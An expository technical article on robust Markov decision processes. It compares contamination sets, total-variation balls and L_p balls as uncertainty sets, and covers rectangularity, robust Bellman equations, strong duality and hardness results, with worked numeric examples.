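# Uncertainty sets in robust reinforcement learning: L_p, total-variation and contamination models compared

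## Planning with uncertain transition probabilities

Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose actions over time when the model of the environment may be wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a rule of behaviour that collects as much reward as possible, usually from a simulator or recorded data. The rule is then used elsewhere, such as on a real floor instead of a simulated one, or for patients who are not in the records. The robust approach replaces the single model with a collection of models and looks for the rule whose worst result over the collection is best. The collection is commonly a contamination set, a total-variation ball or an L_p ball, and this choice can lead to different actions from the same data.

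### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition kernel $P$. The kernel gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Here, states and actions are finite, rewards are known, and only the transition probabilities are uncertain.

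*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example small enough to solve by hand. It has three states, here called Start, Good and Bad. At Start, the agent chooses between two actions, Left and Right. Suppose Left leads to Good with probability 0.2 and to Bad with probability 0.8, and Right has these probabilities swapped. Good and Bad both lead straight back to Start. Each step out of Good gives a reward of 1, and all other steps give 0.

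A policy is a rule for choosing actions. "Always go Right" is a deterministic policy, because it fixes one action for each state. "Toss a fair coin at Start" is a randomised policy. Both are stationary, meaning the choice of action depends only on the current state. In a history-dependent policy, the choice can depend on everything that has happened so far, as in "go Right, but switch to Left for good after the first visit to Bad".

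The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives a reward $t$ steps ahead a weight of $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step ahead and about 0.35 ten steps ahead. This discount can also be read as a 10% chance that the process stops at each step. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter, here 10.

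The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward. "Always go Right" reaches Good with probability 0.8 on every second step, so its value at Start is $0.9 \times 0.8/(1-0.9^2)$, or about 3.79. The coin-tossing policy has value 2.37 and "always go Left" has 0.95.

Comparing every policy in this way soon becomes impossible, since the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Dynamic programming avoids the comparison with a step called the Bellman backup, which takes a current guess $V$ of the values and improves it:

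$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big\}.$$

Value iteration can begin with a guess of zero for every state. The first backup gives Good the value 1 and leaves the other two states at 0. The second gives Start the larger of $0.9 \times 0.2$ and $0.9 \times 0.8$, which is 0.72, obtained by choosing Right. Each backup multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so about sixty backups bring all three values within 0.01 of the true ones. As Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) recall in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, when the kernel is known, some deterministic stationary policy is best from every state at once, and randomising actions or using past history gains nothing. Neither fact holds in general when the kernel is uncertain.

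### When the estimate is wrong

In practice we have to estimate $P$, usually by counting how often each transition occurred. The best policy for the estimate can perform poorly under the true $P$, even when the estimate is close.

Suppose a machine pays 1 in every period until it breaks down, and nothing after that. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$, and the owner can keep the machine or sell it for 60. The owner has watched it run for 100 periods without a breakdown, and so estimates the breakdown probability as zero. On that estimate the machine is worth 100, and the owner keeps it. If the true probability is just one percentage point higher, at 0.01, the machine is worth $1/(1-0.99 \times 0.99)$, or about 50, and selling was the better choice. The owner was not especially unlucky, since a machine with that breakdown rate runs for 100 periods without a breakdown about 37% of the time.

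The damage is large because the same small error recurs in every period, and with this discount factor about a hundred periods matter. In an MDP with many states, the values depend on the kernel through a matrix inverse, so it is hard to tell by inspection which errors matter. In *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, Mastin and Jaillet derive upper bounds on the reward lost when a policy computed from estimated probabilities runs in a system whose true probabilities differ. They do this by tracking how the errors grow as the calculation steps backwards in time.

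Optimisation adds its own bias, because the action with the highest estimated value is likely to be one whose value was overestimated. This effect is known as the optimizer's curse. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, point out that the resulting disappointment is worse in a sequential problem than in a single decision, because it persists through the whole planning period.

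### The robust problem

The remedy is to plan for a set of kernels. Write $\hat P$ for the nominal kernel, the estimated or simulated one, and $\mathcal{P}$ for the uncertainty set, the collection of kernels around $\hat P$ that the policy must guard against. The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi, P),$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ when the true kernel is $P$. It is common to picture the minimum as the work of an adversary, often called "nature", who sees the policy and then picks the worst kernel in the set. The reward a policy earns under that kernel is its robust value. A number called the radius fixes the size of the set, and how to estimate it from data is a separate problem.

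Suppose the machine's uncertainty set contains every breakdown probability from zero up to some radius. With a radius of 0.001, the machine's robust value is 91 and the owner should keep it. With a radius of 0.02, the robust value is about 34 and the owner should sell. The choice changes at a radius of roughly 0.0067. Being too cautious also reduces value, since an owner who sells a machine that never would have broken down gives up 40.

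The support of a distribution is the set of next states to which it gives positive probability. In the owner's nominal kernel, "broken" lies outside the support of "keep running". An uncertainty set that only reweighted the transitions already seen would exclude the breakdown, however large its radius. Whether a set allows new next states is therefore a substantive assumption about which transitions can happen in the world.

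The max-min problem can also change what kind of policy is best. In the example with states Start, Good and Bad, suppose the adversary chooses once, before play begins, between two kernels. In one, Left always leads to Good and Right to Bad, and in the other the reverse holds. The best stationary policy always chooses by coin toss and guarantees 2.37. Grand-Clément gives a better, history-dependent policy that tosses a coin only on the first move. The outcome shows which action leads to Good, and the policy takes that action from then on. It guarantees 4.29, compared with the 4.74 available to someone who knew the kernel from the outset.

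That gain comes from learning which kernel the adversary picked, so it depends on the adversary being stuck with the choice. For arbitrary uncertainty sets the problem is also hard to compute, and even finding the worst kernel for one fixed policy can be NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case). Most of the field therefore places limits on how the adversary may link its choices across states and actions. When it chooses separately for every state-action pair, dynamic programming works again, with a robust Bellman backup:

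$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of permitted next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. This backup differs from the ordinary one only in the minimum inside the braces, whose value depends on the shape of the set.

### Origins

This problem is nearly as old as MDPs. Edward Silver wrote an MIT technical report on it, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963). Ten years later, in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973), Satia and Lave set out a game-theoretic version, which is the max-min problem above, and a Bayesian version, which averages over the unknown probabilities. They also solved the "max-max" case, in which the unknown probabilities are as favourable as possible, and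 used the max-min and max-max results to bound the Bayesian one from below and above. White and Eldeib continued this work in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994), where a finite list of linear inequalities describes what the planner knows about each transition.

The modern form dates from 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published robust versions of dynamic programming. In *Robust dynamic programming*, the report behind his 2005 paper, Iyengar (2002) objected that earlier work gave no method for constructing the set of kernels and that solving the robust problem required at least ten times as much computation as solving the ordinary one. Sets based on statistical confidence regions address both problems. They can be built directly from historical data, and the extra computation is modest, typically a factor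 that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui, who were working on aircraft routing, with obtaining these computational results first.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) made the statistical guarantee explicit. They used a record of past transitions to build a region that contains the true kernel with a chosen probability, say 95%, and then computed a policy with the best worst case over that region. If the region contains the true kernel, the policy earns at least its robust value, so the planner can rely on that figure with at least 95% confidence. The same argument applies to any policy whose worst case is computed correctly, so the guarantee depends on the region containing the true kernel with the stated probability.

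### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

Much of this literature is called "distributionally robust reinforcement learning", a phrase with two meanings. Chi and colleagues use it for the problem above, where the "distributions" are the kernel's next-state distributions and the policy must be robust to a set of them. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise builds its framework around robust MDPs. This is now the usual sense in reinforcement learning.

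In the other sense, the kernel is itself random, and the planner does not know the distribution it is drawn from. The uncertainty set is then a set of priors over kernels. Xu and Mannor (2010) proposed this criterion in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* and showed that it reduces to a standard robust MDP.

The reduction depends on when the kernel is drawn. Take the two extreme kernels from the Start example and give each a prior probability of one half. If nature draws a fresh kernel at every step and the planner never sees the draw, each action reaches Good with probability one half, regardless of what happened before. Only the average kernel matters, and every policy has value 2.37. A set of such priors therefore reduces to a set of average kernels, which is an ordinary uncertainty set. (Grand-Clément's proof also requires the draws to be independent across states and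 the set of averages to be closed and convex.) If nature instead draws one kernel at the beginning and keeps it, the planner can learn which one was drawn, and the history-dependent policy again has value 4.29. This problem does not reduce to an ordinary uncertainty set, and it is intractable in general, even with two possible kernels.

### A test decision

A choice between two actions, which amounts to a single robust Bellman backup, illustrates how the uncertainty sets differ. The three possible next states have values 16.2, 8 and 0. Action A always leads to the state with value 8. Action B leads to the state with value 16.2 or the state with value 0, each with probability 1/2. Both actions have the same immediate reward and discounting is ignored, so only the value of the next state matters.

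| Action | Probability of 16.2 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 0 | Nominal expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 8.1 |

Under the nominal kernel, action B has a value of 8.1 and action A has a value of 8. The margin is deliberately small, so that a little caution could reverse the ranking. An adversary can lower B's value by shifting probability between two states already in its support, but can lower A's value only if the uncertainty set permits a next state that the nominal kernel rules out.

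Write $\hat P$ now for the nominal next-state distribution of one action. The three sets are:

- **Contamination set**, radius $R$: every mixture $(1-R)\hat P + R\,D$, where $D$ is any distribution over the states.
- **Total-variation ball**, radius $\rho$: every distribution $P$ with $\tfrac12 \sum_{s'} |P(s') - \hat P(s')| \le \rho$.
- **L_p ball**, radius $\rho$: every distribution $P$ with $\big(\sum_{s'} |P(s') - \hat P(s')|^p\big)^{1/p} \le \rho$, for a chosen $p \ge 1$.

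With a radius of 0.1 in each set, does B keep its lead under all three? If not, under which sets is A the better choice?

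## Rectangularity, or how independently the worst case is chosen

Each set in the test decision contains the distributions that may follow one action in one state. A planner who looks many steps ahead needs a set of whole kernels, each of which assigns a distribution to every action in every state, and must decide how these distributions may vary together. If the adversary makes action B worse, it may be less able to worsen action A or an action in another state. These dependencies determine whether the whole problem can be split into single backups like the one in the test.

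### Finding the worst kernel can be NP-hard

If the links can take any form, the worst kernel can be hard to find even when the agent has no decisions to make. Grand-Clément shows this with a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. The proof converts a classic NP-hard problem, deciding whether a graph contains a Hamiltonian cycle, into the evaluation of a single policy. A graph is a set of points with arrows between some of them, and a Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the arrows that visits every point exactly once.

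In the conversion, each of the $n$ points becomes a state, and the agent has only one action. The agent starts in state $s_0$, earning 1 whenever it is there and nothing elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains every kernel in which transitions follow the arrows and, for each state, the probabilities of entering it from all states sum to 1. Both conditions are linear, so the set is convex.

The adversary lowers the reward by keeping the agent away from $s_0$. The condition on entry probabilities makes the agent spend equal shares of its time in all the states it can reach from $s_0$, so the adversary cannot trap it elsewhere, and the average time between visits to $s_0$ is at most $n$ steps. If $\tau$ is the random time between visits, the expected discounted reward is $1/(1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}])$. For a given average of $\tau$, this is lowest when $\tau$ does not vary. The expected reward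 is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, with equality only if the agent always returns after exactly $n$ steps.

A kernel that follows a Hamiltonian cycle reaches the bound. If the graph has no such cycle, no kernel reaches it. Every kernel in the set is a mixture of deterministic ones that send the agent round closed loops. Without a Hamiltonian cycle, every loop through $s_0$ is shorter than $n$, so the agent sometimes returns early. With four states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 2.91. If the only arrows join the states in two separate pairs, the agent returns every second step and earns 5.26. A fast method for checking whether the worst case reaches the bound would therefore also detect Hamiltonian cycles quickly.

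Approximating the worst-case value is also hard. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), no algorithm can find it to within $\epsilon$ in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in $\log(1/\epsilon)$, unless P = NP. Ou and Bi prove hardness by reduction from a different problem, satisfying a logical formula, with a state for each clause and a next state for each variable. The difficulty comes from clauses sharing variables, because otherwise each clause could be handled separately.

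Finding the best history-dependent policy is NP-hard in general, even when the uncertainty set contains only two kernels. Evaluating a fixed policy against two kernels is easier, since one can compute its value under each and take the lower.

### Two kinds of independence

Rectangular sets rule out some or all of these links. An uncertainty set is **s-rectangular** if it is a Cartesian product over states,

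$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{P}(s),$$

where each member of $\mathcal{P}(s)$ specifies a next-state distribution for every action in state $s$. The adversary can then pick any member of $\mathcal{P}(s)$ in one state, whatever it picks in the others. A set is **sa-rectangular** if it is a product over state-action pairs,

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}(s,a),$$

so that the adversary also picks separately for each action within a state. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore s-rectangular as well. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, worked with sa-rectangular sets in 2005, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem introduced the name "s-rectangular" in 2013.

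A set is s-rectangular if combining the rows for some states from one of its kernels with the rows for the remaining states from another always gives a kernel in the set. The set in the graph problem is not s-rectangular. One of its kernels may send state 1 to state 2 with certainty and another may send state 3 to state 2 with certainty, but in a kernel that did both, the probabilities of entering state 2 would add up to at least 2.

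The uncertainty set also stops being a product when two states share a parameter. For example, a vendor works for one day at one of two stalls, each of which is a state. The chance of rain, $p$, can be anything from 0 to 1. The ice-cream stall earns 1 on a dry day and 0 in rain. At the umbrella stall, the vendor can stock umbrellas, which earn 1 in rain and lose 1 on a dry day, or stock nothing and earn 0. Since $p$ determines the outcome probabilities at both stalls, the uncertainty set is neither s-rectangular nor sa-rectangular.

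Because the stalls share a parameter, the best action at the umbrella stall depends on how likely the vendor is to be sent there, a probability that a Bellman backup does not use. If the vendor is certain to be at the umbrella stall, the worst case is dry weather, and it is best to stock nothing and earn 0. If a coin toss assigns the stall, dry weather would help at the ice-cream stall. Stocking umbrellas with probability 1/2 then guarantees an expected 0.25, whereas never stocking them guarantees 0. No policy is best for every starting distribution in this example, which follows the structure of one of Grand-Clément's.

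If the two actions of one state share the parameter, the set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. In the example with states Start, Good and Bad, suppose Left leads to Good with probability $p$ and Right leads to Good with probability $1-p$, for any $p$ from 0 to 1. The set is a product over states because nothing outside Start depends on $p$, but it is not a product over actions because making Left worse makes Right better. If Left and Right instead have separate parameters $p_L$ and $p_R$ that vary independently between 0 and 1, the set is sa-rectangular.

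The same distinction applies to the three shapes in the test decision. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 around each state-action pair's distribution gives an sa-rectangular set. If all the actions in a state share a total budget of 0.2, the set is s-rectangular. If one budget covers the whole kernel, the set is neither sa-rectangular nor s-rectangular.

### The adversary's own decision process

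A product structure makes the problem tractable because it turns the adversary's task into an ordinary MDP. Fix a stationary policy for the agent, and write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The adversary's MDP has these parts:

- The states are the same as the agent's.
- In state $s$, an "action" of the adversary is a member of $\mathcal{P}(s)$.
- The adversary's reward is the agent's expected reward with the sign reversed.
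- The next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) P(s' \mid s,a)$.

A deterministic stationary policy in this MDP picks one member of $\mathcal{P}(s)$ for each state. When the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, these policies correspond exactly to the kernels in the set. In the graph problem, some of them would correspond to kernels that violate the condition on entry probabilities.

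If $\mathcal{P}(s)$ is a ball, the adversary has infinitely many actions to choose from. The standard results for MDPs still hold as long as the set is compact, which for a set of probabilities means that it includes its own boundary. It follows that a worst kernel exists, and that one kernel is worst from every starting state at once. The policy's robust value $V$ is the only solution of

$$V(s) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big\}.$$

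This result does not require the set to be convex, for the same reason that an ordinary MDP can have a finite list of separate actions.

### The robust Bellman equation

To find the best policy, the agent maximises over its own choices in each state. For an s-rectangular set the robust Bellman backup is

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big\},$$

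where the maximum is over all ways of randomising among the actions. For an sa-rectangular set the adversary can minimise each term of the sum separately, so the minimum moves inside the braces. What remains is a weighted average of fixed numbers, one for each action. Putting all the weight on the largest is optimal, and this gives the simpler backup with a maximum over single actions.

Value iteration converges because the backup is a contraction, which means it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. For any fixed policy and kernel, the expected next-state values also differ by at most $d$, and discounting reduces this to $\gamma d$. This bound holds for every policy and kernel, so it still holds after taking the minimum over kernels and then the maximum over policies. Each backup therefore multiplies the largest error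 by at most $\gamma$, as in the ordinary case, and repeated backups converge to the unique solution $V^*$ of the robust Bellman equation $V_{\text{new}} = V$.

In the example, suppose the adversary can set the probability of reaching Good anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 after Left, and anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 after Right. With values initialized to zero, the second backup gives Start a value of $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, compared with 0.72 under the nominal kernel. Further backups raise these values to 3.32 and 3.79, and the best action is still Right.

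Grand-Clément also gives a rule for stopping once a backup changes no value by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$. Every value is then within $\epsilon$ of the true one. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the rule is met after at most 70 backups here. A policy that is optimal in the next backup then loses at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.18, in robust value.

The number of backups is about the same as for an ordinary MDP, but each one takes more computation. An sa-rectangular set requires one minimisation for every state-action pair, and an s-rectangular set requires solving a max-min problem in every state. The amount of computation depends on the shape of the set, and *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that it can still be prohibitive in practice.

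Other standard methods also require more computation. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, must solve the adversary's whole MDP at each evaluation. Linear programming solves an ordinary MDP efficiently, but the linear program that Grand-Clément derives for sa-rectangular sets has a separate block of variables for each deterministic policy. Ten states and three actions give 59,049 blocks.

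The contraction argument does not depend on rectangularity, so value iteration also converges for a non-rectangular set, though possibly not to the robust value. The backup minimises separately in each state, so it solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set containing the given one. In the vendor example, value iteration gives 0 for each stall, although the vendor can guarantee 0.25 when a coin toss assigns the stall. In the graph problem with four points and arrows between every pair, it gives 1 instead of 2.91, because the larger set includes a kernel that moves the agent back and forth between two other states forever.

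These answers are safe but too low. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that rectangular models are the only ones that dynamic programming solves correctly for all possible rewards.

### Strong duality and convexity

In the robust problem the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds. If the adversary had to commit first, the agent could choose the best policy for the kernel it faced, and could only do better. Strong duality holds when this advantage is zero:

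$$\min_{P}\,\max_{\pi}\, R(\pi,P)\ -\ \max_{\pi}\,\min_{P}\, R(\pi,P)\ =\ 0,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over stationary policies and $P$ over the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément proves that it holds for every compact, convex, s-rectangular set. The usual minimax theorems do not apply to $R$ directly. They need a function that is concave in one player's choice and convex in the other's, and the return over several steps contains products of probabilities from different steps. Within a single backup, however, the objective is linear in the agent's choice and linear in the adversary's. The proof applies a minimax theorem there, state by state, and rectangularity allows the results to be combined.

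Strong duality also implies that the agent gains nothing by remembering the past. A history-dependent policy cannot guarantee more than the agent would get if the adversary committed to a kernel first. The agent would then know the kernel, so a stationary policy would be enough. By strong duality, some stationary policy guarantees the same amount even when the adversary does not commit first. This policy is best from every starting state, but it may have to randomise. The optimal probabilities can be irrational even when all the inputs are simple fractions.

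When the two actions at Start share a parameter $p$ that can be anything from 0 to 1, choosing between them by coin toss guarantees 2.37. The adversary can hold every policy to 2.37 by setting $p = 1/2$, so it does no worse by choosing $p$ before the policy is chosen. However, finding this kernel and then picking a policy that is optimal for it may not give a robust policy, because all policies are equally good at $p = 1/2$, including "always go Right", whose worst case is 0.

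Now restrict $p$ to the two values 0 and 1. The set is still s-rectangular but no longer convex, and strong duality fails. An adversary that committed first would give the agent 4.74, while the best stationary policy still guarantees only 2.37. The history-dependent policy that tosses a coin only on the first move guarantees

$$0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{0.9^2}{1-0.9^2}\right) \approx 4.29.$$

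The first term in the brackets is the 50% chance of reaching Good on the first move, and the second is the certainty of reaching it on every later move. Allowing $p = 1/2$ makes the outcome of the first move useless as a guide, because both actions then reach Good half the time.

Value iteration is unaffected by this difference because the adversary minimises a linear function of $p$ in each backup. An extreme value of $p$ always attains the minimum, so the backup is the same whether $p$ takes two values or the whole interval between them. For an s-rectangular set that is not convex, value iteration therefore finds the best stationary policy but can miss a better history-dependent one.

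If an sa-rectangular set is compact, that is enough for some deterministic stationary policy to be optimal among all policies. This is because the adversary can choose the worst distribution for each action without knowing which action the agent will take, so it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary commits first.

Satia and Lave noticed in 1973 that robust MDPs resemble stochastic games, in which two players influence how a system moves between states. An sa-rectangular problem corresponds to a game in which the adversary moves after seeing the agent's action, and an s-rectangular problem corresponds to one in which both move simultaneously. When they move simultaneously, the agent may need to randomize its actions, as in rock-paper-scissors.

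The extra independence can greatly lower the guarantee. If the adversary sets $p_L$ and $p_R$ separately, it can make both actions lead to Bad, and then no policy earns any reward.

| What the adversary can choose at Start | Type of set | Best policy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ | s-rectangular, not convex | Toss a coin once, then use the action that leads to Good | 4.29 |
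| Any $p$ from 0 to 1 | s-rectangular, convex | Toss a coin every time | 2.37 |
| $p_L$ and $p_R$ separately, each 0 or 1 | sa-rectangular, not convex | Any policy | 0 |

A planner who believes that exactly one of the two actions leads to Good would rule out the kernel behind the last row. The set includes it only because sa-rectangularity requires every combination.

Contamination sets, total-variation balls and L_p balls are all compact and convex, so these guarantees apply to them in either rectangular form. The guarantees also assume that the rewards are known. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) considers a finite sa-rectangular set of kernels and a finite list of possible cost functions, from which the adversary picks one for the whole problem. Finding a policy within $\gamma^2/(2(2-\gamma))$ of the best is then NP-hard, an error of about 0.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$.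 In the proof, each cost function makes a particular kernel the worst one, so the choice of cost function again links the worst cases in different states. The same paper shows that deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraints of a robust MDP can also be NP-hard, even with sa-rectangular transitions.

### Adversaries that change the kernel over time

So far the adversary has chosen one kernel and kept it. This suits a robot on a floor more slippery than in its simulator, but wind or traffic may change from one step to the next. An adversary that can choose again at every step has more options, so it may do more damage.

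An adversary that can change the kernel over time gains nothing by doing so against a stationary policy if the uncertainty set is compact and s-rectangular. With the agent's policy fixed, the adversary's task is an MDP, and every such MDP has a stationary optimal choice. When the set is also convex, the agent's optimal policy is stationary, so that policy and the robust value are the same whether or not the kernel can change. This assumes that the adversary chooses before it sees the agent's current action. For a compact sa-rectangular set, the result holds even if the adversary sees the action first, and the set need not be convex.

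If the uncertainty set is not convex, an s-rectangular adversary can gain by changing the kernel over time. In the example where $p$ is 0 or 1, it can choose a new value at each visit to Start, so the agent learns nothing about the next choice from its first observation. The guarantee falls from 4.29 to 2.37, and the coin toss is optimal again. If the adversary also sees each action before choosing $p$, it can send the agent to Bad every time, and the guarantee is 0, as in the sa-rectangular case.

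When the set links different states, an adversary can gain from changing the kernel over time, even against a single fixed policy. Grand-Clément's example has two states, one action and a reward of 1 whenever the system stays where it is. The set contains a kernel that sends both states to the first state, a kernel that sends both to the second, and all mixtures of the two. It is convex, but it is not s-rectangular because each kernel must give the next state the same distribution from both states. An adversary that alternates between the two kernels can make the system move at every step, so the agent earns nothing. If the adversary must keep a single kernel, the system stays put at some steps, and the agent earns at least 4.99 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

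## Contamination sets, which allow any transition with a small probability

When every state-action pair has a contamination set with the same radius $R$, the system follows the nominal kernel with probability $1-R$ at each step, and with probability $R$ it moves to a state drawn from a distribution $D$ that the adversary chooses. This makes the minimisations in the robust backup very simple.

Contamination sets come from robust statistics. In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965), Peter Huber studied how to choose between two hypotheses when a small fraction of the data may come from an unknown source, such as recording errors. The usual test multiplies likelihood ratios together, so a single extreme observation can decide the outcome. Huber's version limits the influence of each observation. Wang and Zou applied the same kind of set to transition kernels in *Online Robust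 Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021).

### The backup

The adversary's distribution $D$ affects the backup only through $\sum_{s'} D(s')V(s')$, an average of state values. An average cannot be lower than the lowest value, and the adversary reaches that value by putting all of $D$ on the worst state. The robust Bellman backup is therefore

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') + \gamma R \min_{x} V(x) \Big\}.$$

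The minimum is over all states, so one search through the current values is enough for every state-action pair. In the example with states Start, Good and Bad, the worst state is Bad. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 0.1$, the policy "always go Right" has a robust value of 3.26 at Start, compared with 3.79 under the nominal kernel.

In the test decision, the worst next state has value 0. With $R = 0.1$, action B is worth $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$ and action A is worth $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, so B still ranks higher. The adversary can move the agent to the state with value 0 after action A, even though the nominal kernel rules this out, and it can do so after action B with the same probability. This multiplies both values by $1-R$, so B ranks higher for every radius $R$ below 1.

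### Learning from single transitions

The backup depends on the nominal kernel only through an ordinary expectation, which makes it possible to learn robust values without estimating the kernel. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, then $(1-R)V(s') + R\min_x V(x)$ is an unbiased estimate of the worst-case next value. Wang and Zou build this estimate into Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state. After each transition, robust Q-learning makes the update

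$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)V(s') + \gamma R \min_x V(x)\Big],$$

where $V(x)$ is the highest $Q$ value in state $x$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. (Their paper uses costs instead of rewards, so it has a maximum where this formula has a minimum.)

The method needs no more memory than ordinary Q-learning. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table of $Q$ values has 10,000 entries, whereas a full table of transition probabilities would have 10 million. Wang and Zou prove that the estimates converge to the optimal robust values if the step sizes decrease suitably. An earlier method by Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017) also learned from single transitions, but it replaced the uncertainty set with a looser one that did not depend on the nominal kernel. Its convergence guarantee did not cover discount factors close to 1.

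Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that most improves its value. The robust value may have no gradient where the worst state changes from one state to another, so they derived a substitute that equals the gradient wherever one exists. It has two parts, one for the states the policy visits from the starting state and one for those it visits from the worst state. The second part has $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ times the weight of the first, or 1.9 times when $\gamma = 0.95$ and $R = 0.1$.

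When the policy has a separate parameter for each action in each state, the method converges to the best policy. To bound the number of steps, Wang and Zou replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. Their bound for reaching an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^3$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for the ordinary method.

### The same policy as a smaller discount factor

This extra work is avoidable, because a contamination set with one radius has the same optimal policies as an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor. The last term of the backup, $c = \gamma R \min_x V(x)$, is the same for every state and action. Without it, we have the ordinary backup for the nominal kernel with discount factor $\beta = \gamma(1-R)$. Adding $c$ to every reward raises every value by $c/(1-\beta)$, so the ranking of actions doesn't change.

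Write $W$ for the optimal values of the ordinary MDP with discount factor $\beta$. The optimal robust values are then $V^* = W + c/(1-\beta)$. Since $c$ itself depends on the lowest value of $V^*$, we solve for it and obtain

$$V^*(s) = W(s) + \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,\min_x W(x).$$

In the Start example, $\beta = 0.81$, so $W$ is 1.88 at Start and 1.53 at Bad. The formula gives $1.88 + 0.9 \times 1.53 \approx 3.26$, the same value the robust backup gave.

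The adversary's jump leads to the same state whatever the agent was doing, so an action can affect only the rewards that come before the next jump. With $R = 0.1$, a jump comes every ten steps on average. If $\gamma = 0.95$, the discount factor falls to 0.855 and the effective horizon falls from 20 steps to about 7. The weight on a reward 20 steps ahead falls from 0.36 to 0.04.

The derivation requires the same $R$ for every state-action pair, an unrestricted distribution $D$, and rewards that do not depend on the next state. It also requires contamination to apply in every state. If an episode can end in a state that the adversary cannot disturb, $c$ acts as a bonus or penalty for each further step, unless the lowest value is zero.

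A shorter horizon is reasonable when the agent cannot influence the danger. The owner of the machine that had never broken down should sell it if a breakdown is likely enough, and the contamination set gives this answer. But when the agent can reduce the danger, the same set can make the agent less careful. Suppose a machine earns 1 per period and breaks down for good with probability 0.05 per period unless the owner services it. Servicing prevents breakdowns but reduces earnings to 0.6 per period. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the machine is worth 12 with servicing and 10.26 without, so the owner should service it.

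With $R = 0.1$, the robust values are 4.14 with servicing and 5.33 without, so the robust policy is to stop servicing. The adversary can break a serviced machine as easily as an unserviced one, so servicing is worth less than it costs. The policy changes at a radius of only about 0.021.

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, state the equivalence as a proposition and call the contamination set "very limited" compared with the general sets their method handles. The reduced discount factor had already appeared in Wang and Zou's gradient formula, where a visit $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t(1-R)^t$. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the added term does not depend on the policy, and describes the extension to s-rectangular sets as unclear.

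Despite the proposition, *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses robust Q-learning with a single radius $R$, and justifies the contamination set by its tractability.

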